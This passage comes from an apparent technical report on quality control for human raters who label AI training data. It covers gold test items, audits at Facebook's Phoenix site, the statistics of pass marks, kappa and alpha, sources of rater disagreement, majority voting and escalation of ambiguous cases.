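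The reply is that raters on a project need to share one reading of its policy. If half of them allow answers about the councillor's children and the other half don't, the model learns from contradictory labels, and its behavior may follow neither reading. Raters can disapprove of a rule and still apply it, as judges do. This argument is convincing once the company has decided what its policy means. It is much weaker for the man who died in 1931. The policy's author hasn't chosen an answer for that case, so a leader who pushes the group to agree on one is making policy without telling anyone.

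Some projects treat any disagreement that remains after calibration as a real difference of opinion. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to clarify its guidelines and then had five people label each item. All five labels differed on only about 1% of items, and the researchers argue that unclear guidelines would have scattered the answers more widely. But an ambiguous phrase often has just two plausible readings, which would split five raters three to two.

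The simplest safeguard is to keep the labels from before the discussion, so that the policy's author can see how many raters first interpreted the policy differently. Removing raters for low agreement also needs care, because it can remove dissenters along with careless workers. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team decided whom to exclude and couldn't base its decisions on the methods under test. It excluded one person, and the researchers reported that restoring that person's reviews changed their main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%.

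A project that wants people's own opinions can train them without teaching a shared interpretation. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 people in five countries and told them not to consider what the company might value, but still required them to complete ten training tasks. Some tasks were attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant to the request. Groups of 500 could move on only if they passed at least 85% of these tests and auditors rated at least 85% of the written reasons they checked as medium or high quality. The researchers removed more than 350 people for repeated failures.

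These checks target carelessness rather than unpopular opinions, though auditors may still favor people who explain themselves well in English. A company could have such a panel label a few hundred of the same items as its calibrated raters. It would use the calibrated labels for training and the panel's answers to show the policy's writers where many people would have decided differently.

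## Checking raters with gold items and quality scores

Once raters start on the real work, companies check only a small share of their labels, because rechecking every label would mean paying for the work twice. A company can mix in gold items, have a second person label the same item, or have an auditor mark a random sample of a rater's past decisions. Companies use the scores from these checks to decide who needs coaching, who loses access to the work and whose labels to discard.

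### Making, hiding and refreshing gold items

The vendor Appen calls gold items "test questions." A client picks items from its own data, records the correct answer to each and writes a reason for it. Raters start with a quiz made up only of test questions, and those who pass see more of them mixed into their work. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* suggests 50 to 100 for each job, spread evenly across the possible answers and indistinguishable from the other items. A rater sees each test question only once.

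Raters who miss a test question normally see the answer and the reason for it, which also helps them learn. According to Appen's guide to test questions, a client can hide both the answer and the fact that the item was a test. This stops raters from passing answers to one another, but they no longer learn from their mistakes.

A good gold item has an answer that no careful rater would dispute and looks like ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested the second requirement with 90 people who were choosing between pairs of chatbot answers. Some checks were ordinary pairs with a clear winner, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option." Raters who got every check right also did better on the rest of the work, but the ordinary pairs separated good raters from poor ones more sharply.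 Raters can easily spot an explicit instruction and pay attention for just that item.

Raters can also identify gold items by working together. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in that records a fingerprint of each item and sends it to a shared server. Because a company has far fewer gold items than ordinary ones, each gold item is shown to many more raters, and the server flags the items that recur most. Raters who used the plug-in spent more time on the flagged items but didn't neglect the others, so the quality of their work rose overall. Their quality scores, however, would overstate how carefully they treated the other items. The plug-in can't recognize a new gold item until several people have seen it, which is a good reason to replace the set regularly.

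### Second review and sampled audits

*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, the study of comments about the uprising in Bangladesh, used both gold items and second review. Two raters labeled every comment independently, and a senior reviewer looked at the comments they labeled differently. Labeling everything twice at least doubles the cost, so larger projects usually review a sample. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of feedback on fiction, researchers checked after every batch how often each rater agreed with others and how long they spent per story. They graded the work by hand only when those numbers looked odd, and had other people redo about 360 responses.

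Another option is to compare raters with a better-trained team. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in model graders, had more experienced raters label a random 210 of the same items. The main group matched them 91% of the time on average, and the study concluded that the main group understood the guidelines just as well. By contrast, Facebook's moderators in Phoenix scored about 92% in 2019, and their employer treated that as a failure.

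### What follows from a low score

In the Bangladesh study, raters whose agreement with the gold items fell too low had to stop, retrain on the kinds of cases they had missed and pass the entry test again. The team also checked the batches those raters had been working on and relabeled them where necessary. Other projects remove such raters. For *ViClaim* (2025), a dataset of claims made in videos, researchers contacted raters who drifted from the gold labels and gave more weight in the final labels to raters who matched the gold labels.

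A low score may be information about the item, though all of these responses treat it as information about the rater. *ViClaim* found that disagreement often came from ambiguity in the material rather than poor work. *CEI* (2026), a test of how well models read implied meaning, sent items with low agreement to an expert and did not count the disagreement against anyone. Raters came under suspicion for mechanical habits, such as choosing the same emotion for more than 80% of the scenes. Meta also audits moderators' decisions partly to find gaps in its policies, according to its *Helping reviewers make the right calls* (2024).

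### How little 50 items can show

Suppose a project sets a pass mark of 95% and gives each rater 50 gold items. Passing takes 48 correct answers, because 47 is only 94%. On average, a rater who is right 95% of the time gets 47.5 items right, and one who is right 92% of the time gets 46. Chance can easily make up that difference. If the raters' mistakes are independent, the better rater passes 54% of the time and the weaker one 23%. Both are about equally likely to score exactly 47 (22% and 20%).

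The project could hold off until a score is too low to blame on luck. Under a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level, a rater would have to drop to 43 correct answers out of 50 before the project could conclude that their accuracy was below 95%. The 92% rater scores that badly only about one time in ten. To catch this rater 80% of the time, the project needs many more items:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.92 × 0.08)) ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 480

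The 0.03 is the gap between the two raters, and each square root measures how much a single answer varies at that level of accuracy. The 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% test and an 80% chance of detection. If the project knows neither rater's true accuracy, showing that one is better than the other would take more than 1,000 items per rater.

Few projects can test each rater on 480 gold items. The Bangladesh study made a reasonable 2% of its items gold, but a rater would then have to label 24,000 items to see 480 gold ones. The formula also assumes that raters don't react to the test. Liu and colleagues argue that raters who know the pass mark will reduce their effort until they only just pass. In their model, the uncertainty about who passes then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), far more slowly than the exponential rate when effort is fixed.

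### When the key rests on an ambiguous clause

The privacy clause from the calibration example shows a different problem. Suppose its author wrote the answer key before anyone noticed that "private individuals" had two readings, and three in every 50 gold items depend on the reading. Marek reads the clause differently from the author, applies his reading every time and makes no other mistakes. He gets 47 out of 50, or 94%, and fails.

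A larger test doesn't help him, because he misses about 29 of 480 gold items and still scores 94%. On the smaller test, a rater who doesn't know what the clause means and flips a coin on those three items has a seven in eight chance of getting at least one right and passing.

| Rater | Chance of passing with 50 gold items | Chance of passing with 480 |
|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | 54% | 55% |
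| Right 92% of the time | 23% | Under 1% |
| Perfect, but always takes the other reading of the clause | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect, but flips a coin on the clause | 88% | Almost 100% |

The first row shows why a pass mark shouldn't equal the accuracy a company hopes for. A rater whose true accuracy is 95% will fall below a 95% mark almost half the time, however long the test. The last two rows matter more for policy work. The project loses the consistent rater, even though that rater would give a model coherent data and would be easy to correct with one sentence of explanation.

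### Accuracy at Facebook's Phoenix site

Facebook's contractors are the best-documented case of people working under such a score. Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a vendor that employed about 1,000 moderators in Phoenix, for *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*. Facebook told its vendors to put accuracy above every other measure, and defined it as how often its own staff agreed with the contractors' decisions. The target was 95%, and the Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. Facebook's targets varied. Vice reported in 2018 that the company was aiming for an error rate below 1%, and Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's summary of Newton's June 2019 follow-up article gives the Tampa site's target as 98%.

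Newton follows a moderator he calls Miguel, who handled up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. Facebook randomly picked 50 or 60 of his roughly 1,500 weekly decisions for review. A quality worker at Cognizant marked them, and Facebook employees checked some of the marking. The quality worker earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel. Miguel had to choose both the right action and the right reason, so correctly removing a post but citing the wrong rule counted as an error.

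Newton reports that scoring below 95% put a moderator's job at risk, and three errors in 50 audited decisions give a score of 94%. By the same arithmetic as before, a moderator whose true accuracy was 95% would miss the target in 46% of weeks with 50 audits and in about 35% of weeks with 60. Collecting 480 audited decisions would take eight to ten weeks, and Facebook would have changed its policies four or five times in that period.

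The score was much more informative about the site as a whole. Auditing 50 decisions a week from each of a thousand moderators gives about 50,000 decisions, enough to measure the average to within a fraction of a point, so luck can't explain why Phoenix stayed below 95%. But the average doesn't show whether the moderators were careless, their several sources of guidance contradicted one another, or hundreds of people had settled on a reasonable reading that the auditors didn't share.

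Miguel also distrusted the figure because "accuracy is only judged by agreement," as he told Newton. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, he said, the decision would count as correct.

Moderators could appeal an error, which they called "getting the point back". A quality worker's decision stood unless it was overturned, so moderators had good reason to contest every error. Cognizant then began requiring a more senior contractor to approve each appeal first. Some moderators took their cases to Facebook, but Newton heard that the company had a backlog and sometimes didn't reach a case before Cognizant had fired the moderator. Randy, a former quality worker, said that moderators confronted him in the parking lot five or six times in a year to make him change a ruling, and he began bringing a gun to work. One of these disputes was over whether a photograph showed a full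 areola.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Newton that such stories didn't reflect most contractors' daily experience. Five workers he met on an official visit, with their boss beside them, said they felt safe and supported. Moderators in Austin, who worked for a different vendor, also complained about the scoring. Dwoskin reports in *Inside Facebook, moderators are waging a quiet battle* that Facebook had told vendors not to press moderators to meet quotas, but the Austin moderators said the constant measurement of accuracy was just as much pressure.

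Human moderators' accuracy has since become the standard for judging the AI systems replacing them. By June 2026, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement from Meta that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting on posts that break the rules, and reports employees' complaints that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English. The meaning of the 13% figure depends on whose decisions Meta counted as correct.

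### Predicting the person who wrote the key

A moderator in Miguel's position can keep a good score by predicting the auditor's answer instead of working out what the policy means. The two usually match, but where a clause is ambiguous they don't, and moderators who guess the auditor's reading score better. As in a calibration session, that serves the company if the policy's author chose the reading, but not if a vendor's quality analyst wrote the key in an afternoon. Raters who read the clause differently can adopt the key's answer, keep losing points or leave. Whichever they do, agreement rises and the clause no longer seems to the policy's author to cause trouble, although nobody has decided what it means.

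Scoring raters by agreement alone has a similar effect. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways of finding bad raters from their labels, using two datasets in which other checks had already identified spammers, people who gave junk answers. In one dataset, 123 people had rated the same 350 items for safety, and 19 of them were spammers. The methods worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters. Beyond about 5%, they removed honest raters who disagreed with the majority, and the average rating drifted away from the honest raters' average. On the second dataset, an opinion survey, no method classified people more accurately than leaving everyone in.

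Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat one answer, so their answers were less random than those of honest raters. Someone who always picks the most common label can agree with the majority quite often, and more often than a thoughtful dissenter.

Adjusting the formula for ambiguity hasn't solved this. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) describes a score that penalizes raters less for disagreeing about unclear items, but in Fleisig and colleagues' tests, CrowdTruth reduced the variety of opinion faster than the other methods. Raters in both datasets gave their own views, so the results apply less directly to raters following a company's rules. They are still a reason not to routinely remove the lowest-scoring tenth of a team.

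### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to use gold items only for clear cases. Liu and colleagues use a reward model to select the pairs it predicts with the most certainty. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. However, such a test catches little besides carelessness. A rater who misreads every borderline case can get full marks, so a project still needs people to read a sample of the hard cases, preferably without turning the result into a score.

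For preference pairs, even that may not be enough, because two careful people can prefer different answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely by the same team, describes comparison with experts as the industry's main method but finds that it works poorly for preferences for this reason. The paper proposes checking whether raters are consistent with themselves. Marek would easily pass this check, but so would a rater who consistently misunderstood the task, so it can only supplement the others.

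Appen lets clients accept several answers to a gold item. If a tweet is between "slightly positive" and "highly positive", a rater can choose either. This is sensible for a scale, though it makes the test easier to pass by guessing. It doesn't work for a yes-or-no label, because every rater would pass an item that accepts both answers. An ambiguous yes-or-no item has to come out of the gold set and go to the policy's author.

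Appeals take up reviewers' time, and raters will overuse them if every lost point threatens their income. Appen's software has a simple appeals process in which raters mark a test question as unfair and give a reason. If the client then corrects or disables the question, the software rescores everyone who missed it, and anyone it had shut out can return to work. Phoenix had an appeals process too, but a useful one also needs a judge who didn't mark the original answer, a decision before anyone loses a job, and a way for successful appeals to change the answer key for everyone.

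Companies can also audit the answer key, starting with the gold items that raters miss most often. In one example from Appen's guide to monitoring test questions, every rater had marked a tweet "negative" where the key had "neutral", and the raters were right. In another, every rater reported that a tweet had 11 likes, and the key was probably out of date. Appen automatically pauses a job when too many people miss or contest its test questions. A high miss rate can also come from a shared misunderstanding among raters, so someone who knows the policy has to look at each case.

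That search will miss ambiguous items on which most raters have already learned the expected answer. A company can find those by giving the gold items, without the key, to people who have read the written instructions but never worked on the project. A handful of people may be too few. According to The Decoder's report on a Google study, which Korn and Welty (2026) introduce in *Building better AI benchmarks*, the usual three to five raters per item often aren't enough where people disagree. Ten people labeling 50 gold items would produce 500 labels, about a third of what Miguel got through in a week.

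## Measuring disagreement and finding its cause

The ten people in that test would probably disagree on some of the 50 gold items. The company would want to know how serious the disagreement is and whether it comes from the readers, the policy's wording or the items. Agreement statistics measure how much raters disagree, but to find out why, a company has to study the patterns in their labels or ask the same people again.

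### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Raters who mark nearly everything "safe" will score well on it even if they have different ideas of "unsafe". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each kept their own overall rate of "safe" and "unsafe" labels but handed them out at random. Suppose two raters label one batch of 100 answers in which violations are rare and another in which they are common:

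| | Mostly safe batch | Evenly mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "unsafe" | 8 | 44 |
| Both raters say "safe" | 80 | 44 |
| Only rater A says "unsafe" | 6 | 6 |
| Only rater B says "unsafe" | 6 | 6 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Chance agreement | 76% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.76 |

In the mostly safe batch, each rater marks 14 answers unsafe. If they assigned these labels at random, both would say "unsafe" for about 2% of the answers (0.14 × 0.14) and "safe" for about 74% (0.86 × 0.86). Chance agreement is therefore 76%, and their actual agreement of 88% is only halfway from there to 100%. In the evenly mixed batch, chance agreement is 50%, so the same 88% is a better result.

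Raw agreement shows how many labels a second rater would contest, here about one in eight, but not whether the raters share an idea of "unsafe". Of the 20 answers in the mostly safe batch that at least one rater called unsafe, both raters called only eight unsafe. A rater who marked everything "safe" without reading it would have matched the other rater 86% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

A lower kappa doesn't prove that raters understand the policy less well, though. If each rater independently mislabels 6.4% of answers, safe and unsafe alike, they would on average produce the mostly safe counts if about 9 of the 100 answers really broke the policy, and the evenly mixed counts if 50 did. The same two raters, with the same error rate, can get a kappa of 0.50 or 0.76 depending on which answers the vendor sends them. A company that rewrites a clause and sees kappa rise should check that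 the new batch contains about as many violations as the old one.

Kappa also doesn't show the direction of a disagreement. If rater A alone had called all 12 split answers in the mostly safe batch unsafe, kappa would be 0.52, almost the same as before. But a one-sided split suggests that rater A reads the clause more strictly, which a company can follow up. Kraus and Kroll found a similar split between two automatic filters for controversial questions. The filters agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09. One filter flagged 988 questions that the other let through, and the reverse happened 23 times. Kraus and Kroll advise using statistics like kappa instead of raw agreement, but the four counts are more useful than either.

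Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger panels by counting the pairs of raters who agree on each item. If three raters split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the item scores one third. The kappa formula then uses the average score across items in place of raw agreement, and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole panel used each label. Every item needs the same number of ratings.

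Krippendorff's alpha also works when some items have more labels than others, which is normal in large projects. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For ratings on a scale, it can treat 1 versus 5 as a larger disagreement than 4 versus 5, as can weighted kappa. Neither alpha nor kappa can show whether a set of disagreements comes from one badly written policy clause or from unrelated mistakes.

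### Agreement in real preference data

Many published agreement figures, such as the 73% among InstructGPT's screened raters in 2022, are now mainly of historical interest because they concern answers from much weaker models. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two later datasets of preference pairs, though these too predate today's models. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Not counting ties and slight preferences, raters favored different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the items with high disagreement, so anyone who measured agreement on that version would have overestimated it.

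The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and assigned each one or more causes. Length was the most common, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In MultiPref, 20% involved two different ways of refusing or correcting the user, the kind of choice that a clause about preachy refusals is supposed to settle. The causes were also hard to diagnose. When three of the researchers independently labeled the same pairs, their kappa was just under 0.6.

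Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. That is probably right for these datasets, but a company could settle some matters of taste in its rater instructions. If the instructions said how long an answer to a simple question should be, many of the disagreements over length might disappear.

About a fifth of the split pairs had an unclear request. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", and one answer described the database while the other acted it out. A rater could not learn which the user wanted from any change to a behavior policy. Such cases do not clearly fit the division into operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts disagreement by whether it comes from the data, the task or the rater, so it has a category for unclear items. It also separates random variation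 from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

### Labeling the same items twice

If raters disagree about an item because it is ambiguous, they should disagree about it whatever the question format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. They gave 33 computer science students an hour of training but deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions. The same two students labeled each pair in two formats, at different times and in a different order. In one format, they rated each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose the better one or neither, and said how much better it was.

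The students agreed about equally well in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices, which is evidence against the common belief that comparisons give more reliable data. But they disagreed about different items in each format. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart, and only about a quarter of the ambiguous items in one format were also ambiguous in the other. Language models that labeled the same data disagreed about yet other items.

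Individual students weren't very consistent either. A student's ratings and choices favored the same result (one answer, the other, or a tie) 60% of the time. Two different students made the same choice 59% of the time, although the gap between these figures is wider after correcting for chance.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the difficulty comes more from the design of the task than from the items. The evidence is incomplete because no student repeated the same format. Some of the change between formats may be ordinary inconsistency, like the inconsistency of raters who judged the same chatbot answers again after three days. With two labels per item, one careless click can also make an item look ambiguous. Still, a company that finds a cluster of split items should have raters label them in a second format before it rewrites the policy.

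The experiment also shows how easily a project can improve its statistics. When the researchers removed the ambiguous items, 10% to 13% of the data, kappa rose to about 0.7 in both formats, although the students hadn't become any better at judging quality.

### Inferring each rater's rules

To find out why raters disagree, Oesterling and colleagues try to work out each rater's rules from the labels alone, using what they call Annotator Policy Models. They argue that asking raters directly adds a lot of work and that people often give reasons they thought of afterward.

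They applied the method to DICES, a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built at Google to study differing views of safety (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). It contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each of 123 raters in the US labeled every conversation by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" made the rater's label "unsafe". Google safety experts who write rater guidelines also labeled the conversations.

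The method has five steps:

1. The researchers use a language model to draft a list of concepts that could matter to safety, and edit it by hand. For DICES, the list includes things the chatbot does, such as asking a follow-up question.
2. Another language model marks which concepts appear in each conversation. The concepts are supposed to be facts, such as "the user makes a false claim", and not judgments about harm.
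3. An algorithm looks for a few rules that reproduce one rater's labels. Each rule is a combination of concepts, and a conversation that fits any rule counts as unsafe. Everything else counts as safe.
4. The same algorithm produces a set of rules from the experts' labels.
5. The researchers list the rules that the rater's model has and the expert model lacks, then read the conversations that fit them.

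Oesterling and colleagues found three patterns in how raters disagreed with experts, who had passed the replies in all the examples. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though the chatbot had replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Some treated follow-up questions about a harmful topic as unsafe because they could encourage the user to continue.

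The researchers classify the first pattern as an operational failure, since the raters' task was to judge the chatbot's reply. The form may have contributed to it. Aroyo and colleagues describe its questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content, while the screen highlighted the chatbot's last turn. A rater who judged the whole conversation may have been following the question literally. In that case, a clearer question would help more than retraining.

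Deflection and follow-up questions are better examples of policy ambiguity. The guidelines were apparently unclear about whether a chatbot may respond to a flat-earth believer by changing the subject. Both readings are reasonable, and the policy's author could choose between them by adding a sentence.

### What the rules leave out

In all three patterns, raters were stricter than the experts, but most disagreements in DICES involve raters who were more lenient. After removing 19 raters for poor work, Aroyo and colleagues found that the majority of raters disagreed with the experts on 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. Reversing the comparison to list the expert rules that a rater's model lacks might show which harms the raters overlooked or didn't mind. Oesterling and colleagues describe using all 123 raters,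 apparently including the 19, so some of the odd rules may come from people who weren't reading the conversations.

The reported accuracy of more than 80% comes from tests on language models acting as raters. In one test, the researchers told one model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference. That is a good check, but people are less consistent than a model with a one-line instruction, and 350 labels per person is a small sample for finding rules with several conditions.

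The results also depend on which concepts are on the list. If the list has no concept for sarcasm, no rule can mention it, and the algorithm may instead pick a concept that tends to appear alongside sarcasm. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the rules show what raters disagree about but not why. One rater may object to a deflection because it seems to endorse the user's claim, and another because it seems rude. The researchers haven't yet tested whether using these rules to rewrite a policy makes raters agree more.

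### Differences between groups

Oesterling and colleagues also built a model for each demographic group from the labels most of its members chose. Compared with raters from Generation X and older, millennials had an extra rule against kind replies that change the subject after a false claim. The rule applied to a conversation in which the user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot eventually asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Raters with a college degree objected to a reply about tea for a cough that could pass for medical advice, while those with a high school education or less accepted it.

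The researchers don't claim that age or education causes these differences, and other evidence suggests that such traits predict individual labels poorly. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 requests from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Rater traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% with combinations of traits included. Features of the requests explained about 27%, partly because Li and colleagues chose requests that ranged from harmless to appalling. Still, a company can't use a rater's demographics to predict how they will read a clause.

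Which group agrees most depends on the statistic. In DICES, Latine raters ranked highest on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters ranked highest when Aroyo and colleagues measured the share of each group that chose its most popular answer. A group that marks most conversations "safe" will score high on the second measure even if its members object to different things.

### Labels made up on the spot

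Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often may not have the views that everything so far assumes they have. They start from survey research in which people who answered the same political question months apart sometimes gave almost random answers. In other experiments, people built a preference when asked for one, out of whatever the wording brought to mind.

The same person can give very different scores to the same or nearly the same text. In one dataset, a rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In Li and colleagues' data, someone gave the maximum harm score to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to nearly the same request worded differently. These are extreme cases. For the three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent,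 71% of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

To measure each rater's inconsistency, the researchers first used three language models to sort Li and colleagues' requests into themes, such as harm to children, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For every theme in which a rater had scored at least five requests, they calculated how much the scores varied. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores:

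inconsistency = variance within a theme ÷ expected variance in a random set of the same size

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most raters averaged below 1. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest.

A serious weakness of the test is that it can make good judgment look inconsistent. Li and colleagues wrote requests at every level of harm, so one theme can contain both an innocent question about schools and a request for help with grooming. A rater who correctly scores these at 5 and 95 gets a higher inconsistency ratio because of the spread, while a rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions children looks consistent. This may partly explain why "consistent" raters seemed stricter.

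The study's simulation repeatedly drew five raters for each of 150 requests and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the result for 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The study's best-known figure, that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of requests, seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. If so, the filter flipped about 11%.

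Dropping half the raters at random would probably have caused some of those flips, but the researchers don't report that comparison. Li and colleagues also deliberately filled their dataset with borderline requests, where a small shift can change the majority, so the figure for an ordinary safety dataset would probably be lower.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency won't average out over many labels because it leans toward leniency, though this depends on their disputed measure. They also say that carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks. In response to concerns about the expense of checking, they suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, which would add 5% to 10% to the cost. They concede that nobody knows how common the problem is in companies' own data, or whether filtering would produce a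 better reward model.

The argument applies less to raters who work from a detailed policy. Both datasets asked for personal judgments, and Li and colleagues gave their raters little more than one example for each end of the scale. A rater with a written rule can consult it on a second reading. Repeating items is still useful, because a clause that the same person applies differently from week to week gives too little guidance. But repetition won't reveal a misunderstanding that a rater applies consistently.

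### What majority voting does

Majority voting works well when most raters understand the rule and a few slip up, but badly when a clause has two readings. Suppose 60% of a project's raters read a clause strictly, 40% read it leniently, and the project assigns three of them at random to each answer. Where the two readings lead to different verdicts, the majority will follow the strict one on about 65% of answers and the lenient one on the rest. Each verdict goes into the training data as if the matter were settled. Using five raters per answer only raises the strict share to 68%. With 123 raters, as in DICES, the strict reading would win almost every time, and the policy's author might never learn of the other one.

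Reward models can reproduce this false certainty. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined scores from HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average where raters had agreed, and by 1.22 where they had split. Ordinary reward models trained on every rater's individual labels also failed to distinguish contested pairs from clear ones.

Before settling disagreements by vote, a project can check for their causes, starting with the least expensive check. Giving raters some items twice shows whether they judge the same item consistently. Asking a rater to describe the task in their own words catches misunderstandings. A calibration session can address the disagreements that remain. If raters still disagree afterward, it helps to ask them separately whether the policy forbids the answer and whether it should. If they agree on the first question but not the second,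 they have different values, and the company has to decide whose view counts.

The table shows how these checks apply to each cause. The studies above support its rows to varying degrees, but none tested the whole sequence.

| Cause | Sign | Check that confirms it | Right response | What majority voting does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | Labels contradict a plain instruction, often from a few raters or on one question | The rater describes the task wrongly, and the labels change after a short correction | Retrain the rater or fix the form, then relabel | Removes the error if few raters make it, and adopts it if most do |
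| Policy ambiguity | Raters split in the same way on many items under one clause, and each is consistent | The split shrinks on new items after the author rules on the clause | Rewrite the clause and relabel the affected items | Picks a reading without the author's knowledge, and may pick differently from item to item |
| Value pluralism | The split survives a clear ruling or reappears as objections to it | Raters agree on what the policy forbids but not on what it should forbid | Decide whose view counts, and keep a record of the dissent | Erases the minority's view |
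| Unclear item | Raters split on one item but agree on similar ones | The split disappears when raters get the missing context | Add the context or drop the item | Turns a near coin toss into a firm label |
| Unstable judgment | The same rater changes labels on repeated or reworded items | The changes continue when the rater has enough time and passes attention checks | Ask a narrower question and allow "can't judge" as an answer | Averages out random changes, but keeps any bias that the wording gives everyone |

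## Escalating cases the instructions do not settle

A company can run those checks only on labels it already has, but raters can raise a problem sooner, while the response is still on their screen. Oesterling and colleagues give an example that would puzzle a careful rater, in which a chatbot declines an unsafe request and then shows the user how to search for the answer. If the instructions tell raters to pass refusals and fail responses that help with harmful requests, this response qualifies for both labels.

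Suppose Ines, from the calibration example, gets this answer. She flags it and explains the problem in a sentence. Her team lead looks for an earlier ruling, finds none and forwards the case to the policy's author at the AI company. The author decides that the search tips count as help, so the answer fails. The lead then shares the decision with Ines and everyone else labeling under the same rule. Escalation means sending a case up like this to someone with the authority to settle it.

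### What raters may flag, and what it costs them

Some projects define an unclear case very narrowly. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of how safely models handle questions that depend on local culture, let raters answer "unsure" only if they couldn't assess the response at all, and required them to justify it in writing. For borderline cases, raters had to consult the written standards again. This stops raters from avoiding difficult judgments, but it doesn't help a rater who has reread the standards and still finds them ambiguous. The guide for OpenAI's Project Lily has contractors escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns" or personal information, as Cox reports, but a contractor who can't decide whether a reply is "appropriately warm" apparently has to guess.

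Skipping a task is a weaker alternative to escalating it. The lawyers who rated legal work for *JudgmentBench* (2026) could click "Skip Task" when a task fell outside their practice area. Google's contractors at the outsourcing company GlobalLogic, who rate answers from its Gemini chatbot, had a similar option until Google withdrew it in December 2024. Under the new rules, according to Android Authority, they were not to skip prompts that need specialized knowledge and were instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche question about cardiology, which a rater without scientific training could previously have skipped.

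Skipping a task makes sense when a rater lacks the knowledge to judge it, because the next rater may have that knowledge. Skipping doesn't resolve an ambiguous rule, because the next rater gets the same wording and may just be less bothered by the ambiguity. The policy's author also never hears about the problem.

Companies also have to decide whether to pay raters for flagging. Some of the *JudgmentBench* lawyers made $100 to $150 an hour, so skipping a task cost them nothing. Raters on piece rates lose money whenever they stop to write a question, but if a flag pays the full rate, they can flag whatever looks tiring. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, capped skips and discards at 5% of items for rating single answers and 40% for ranking several. Exceeding the cap triggered a check of both the prompts and the rater's readiness, which is fair. But if 5% of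 the answers in a rating job really are ambiguous, a conscientious rater uses up the whole allowance on them. Separately, raters who were unsure how to proceed with a prompt could flag it for ethics coordinators. Keeping flags and skips apart is sensible, and a company could pay for flags while capping skips, with the lead checking a sample of the flags for laziness.

### While the case waits

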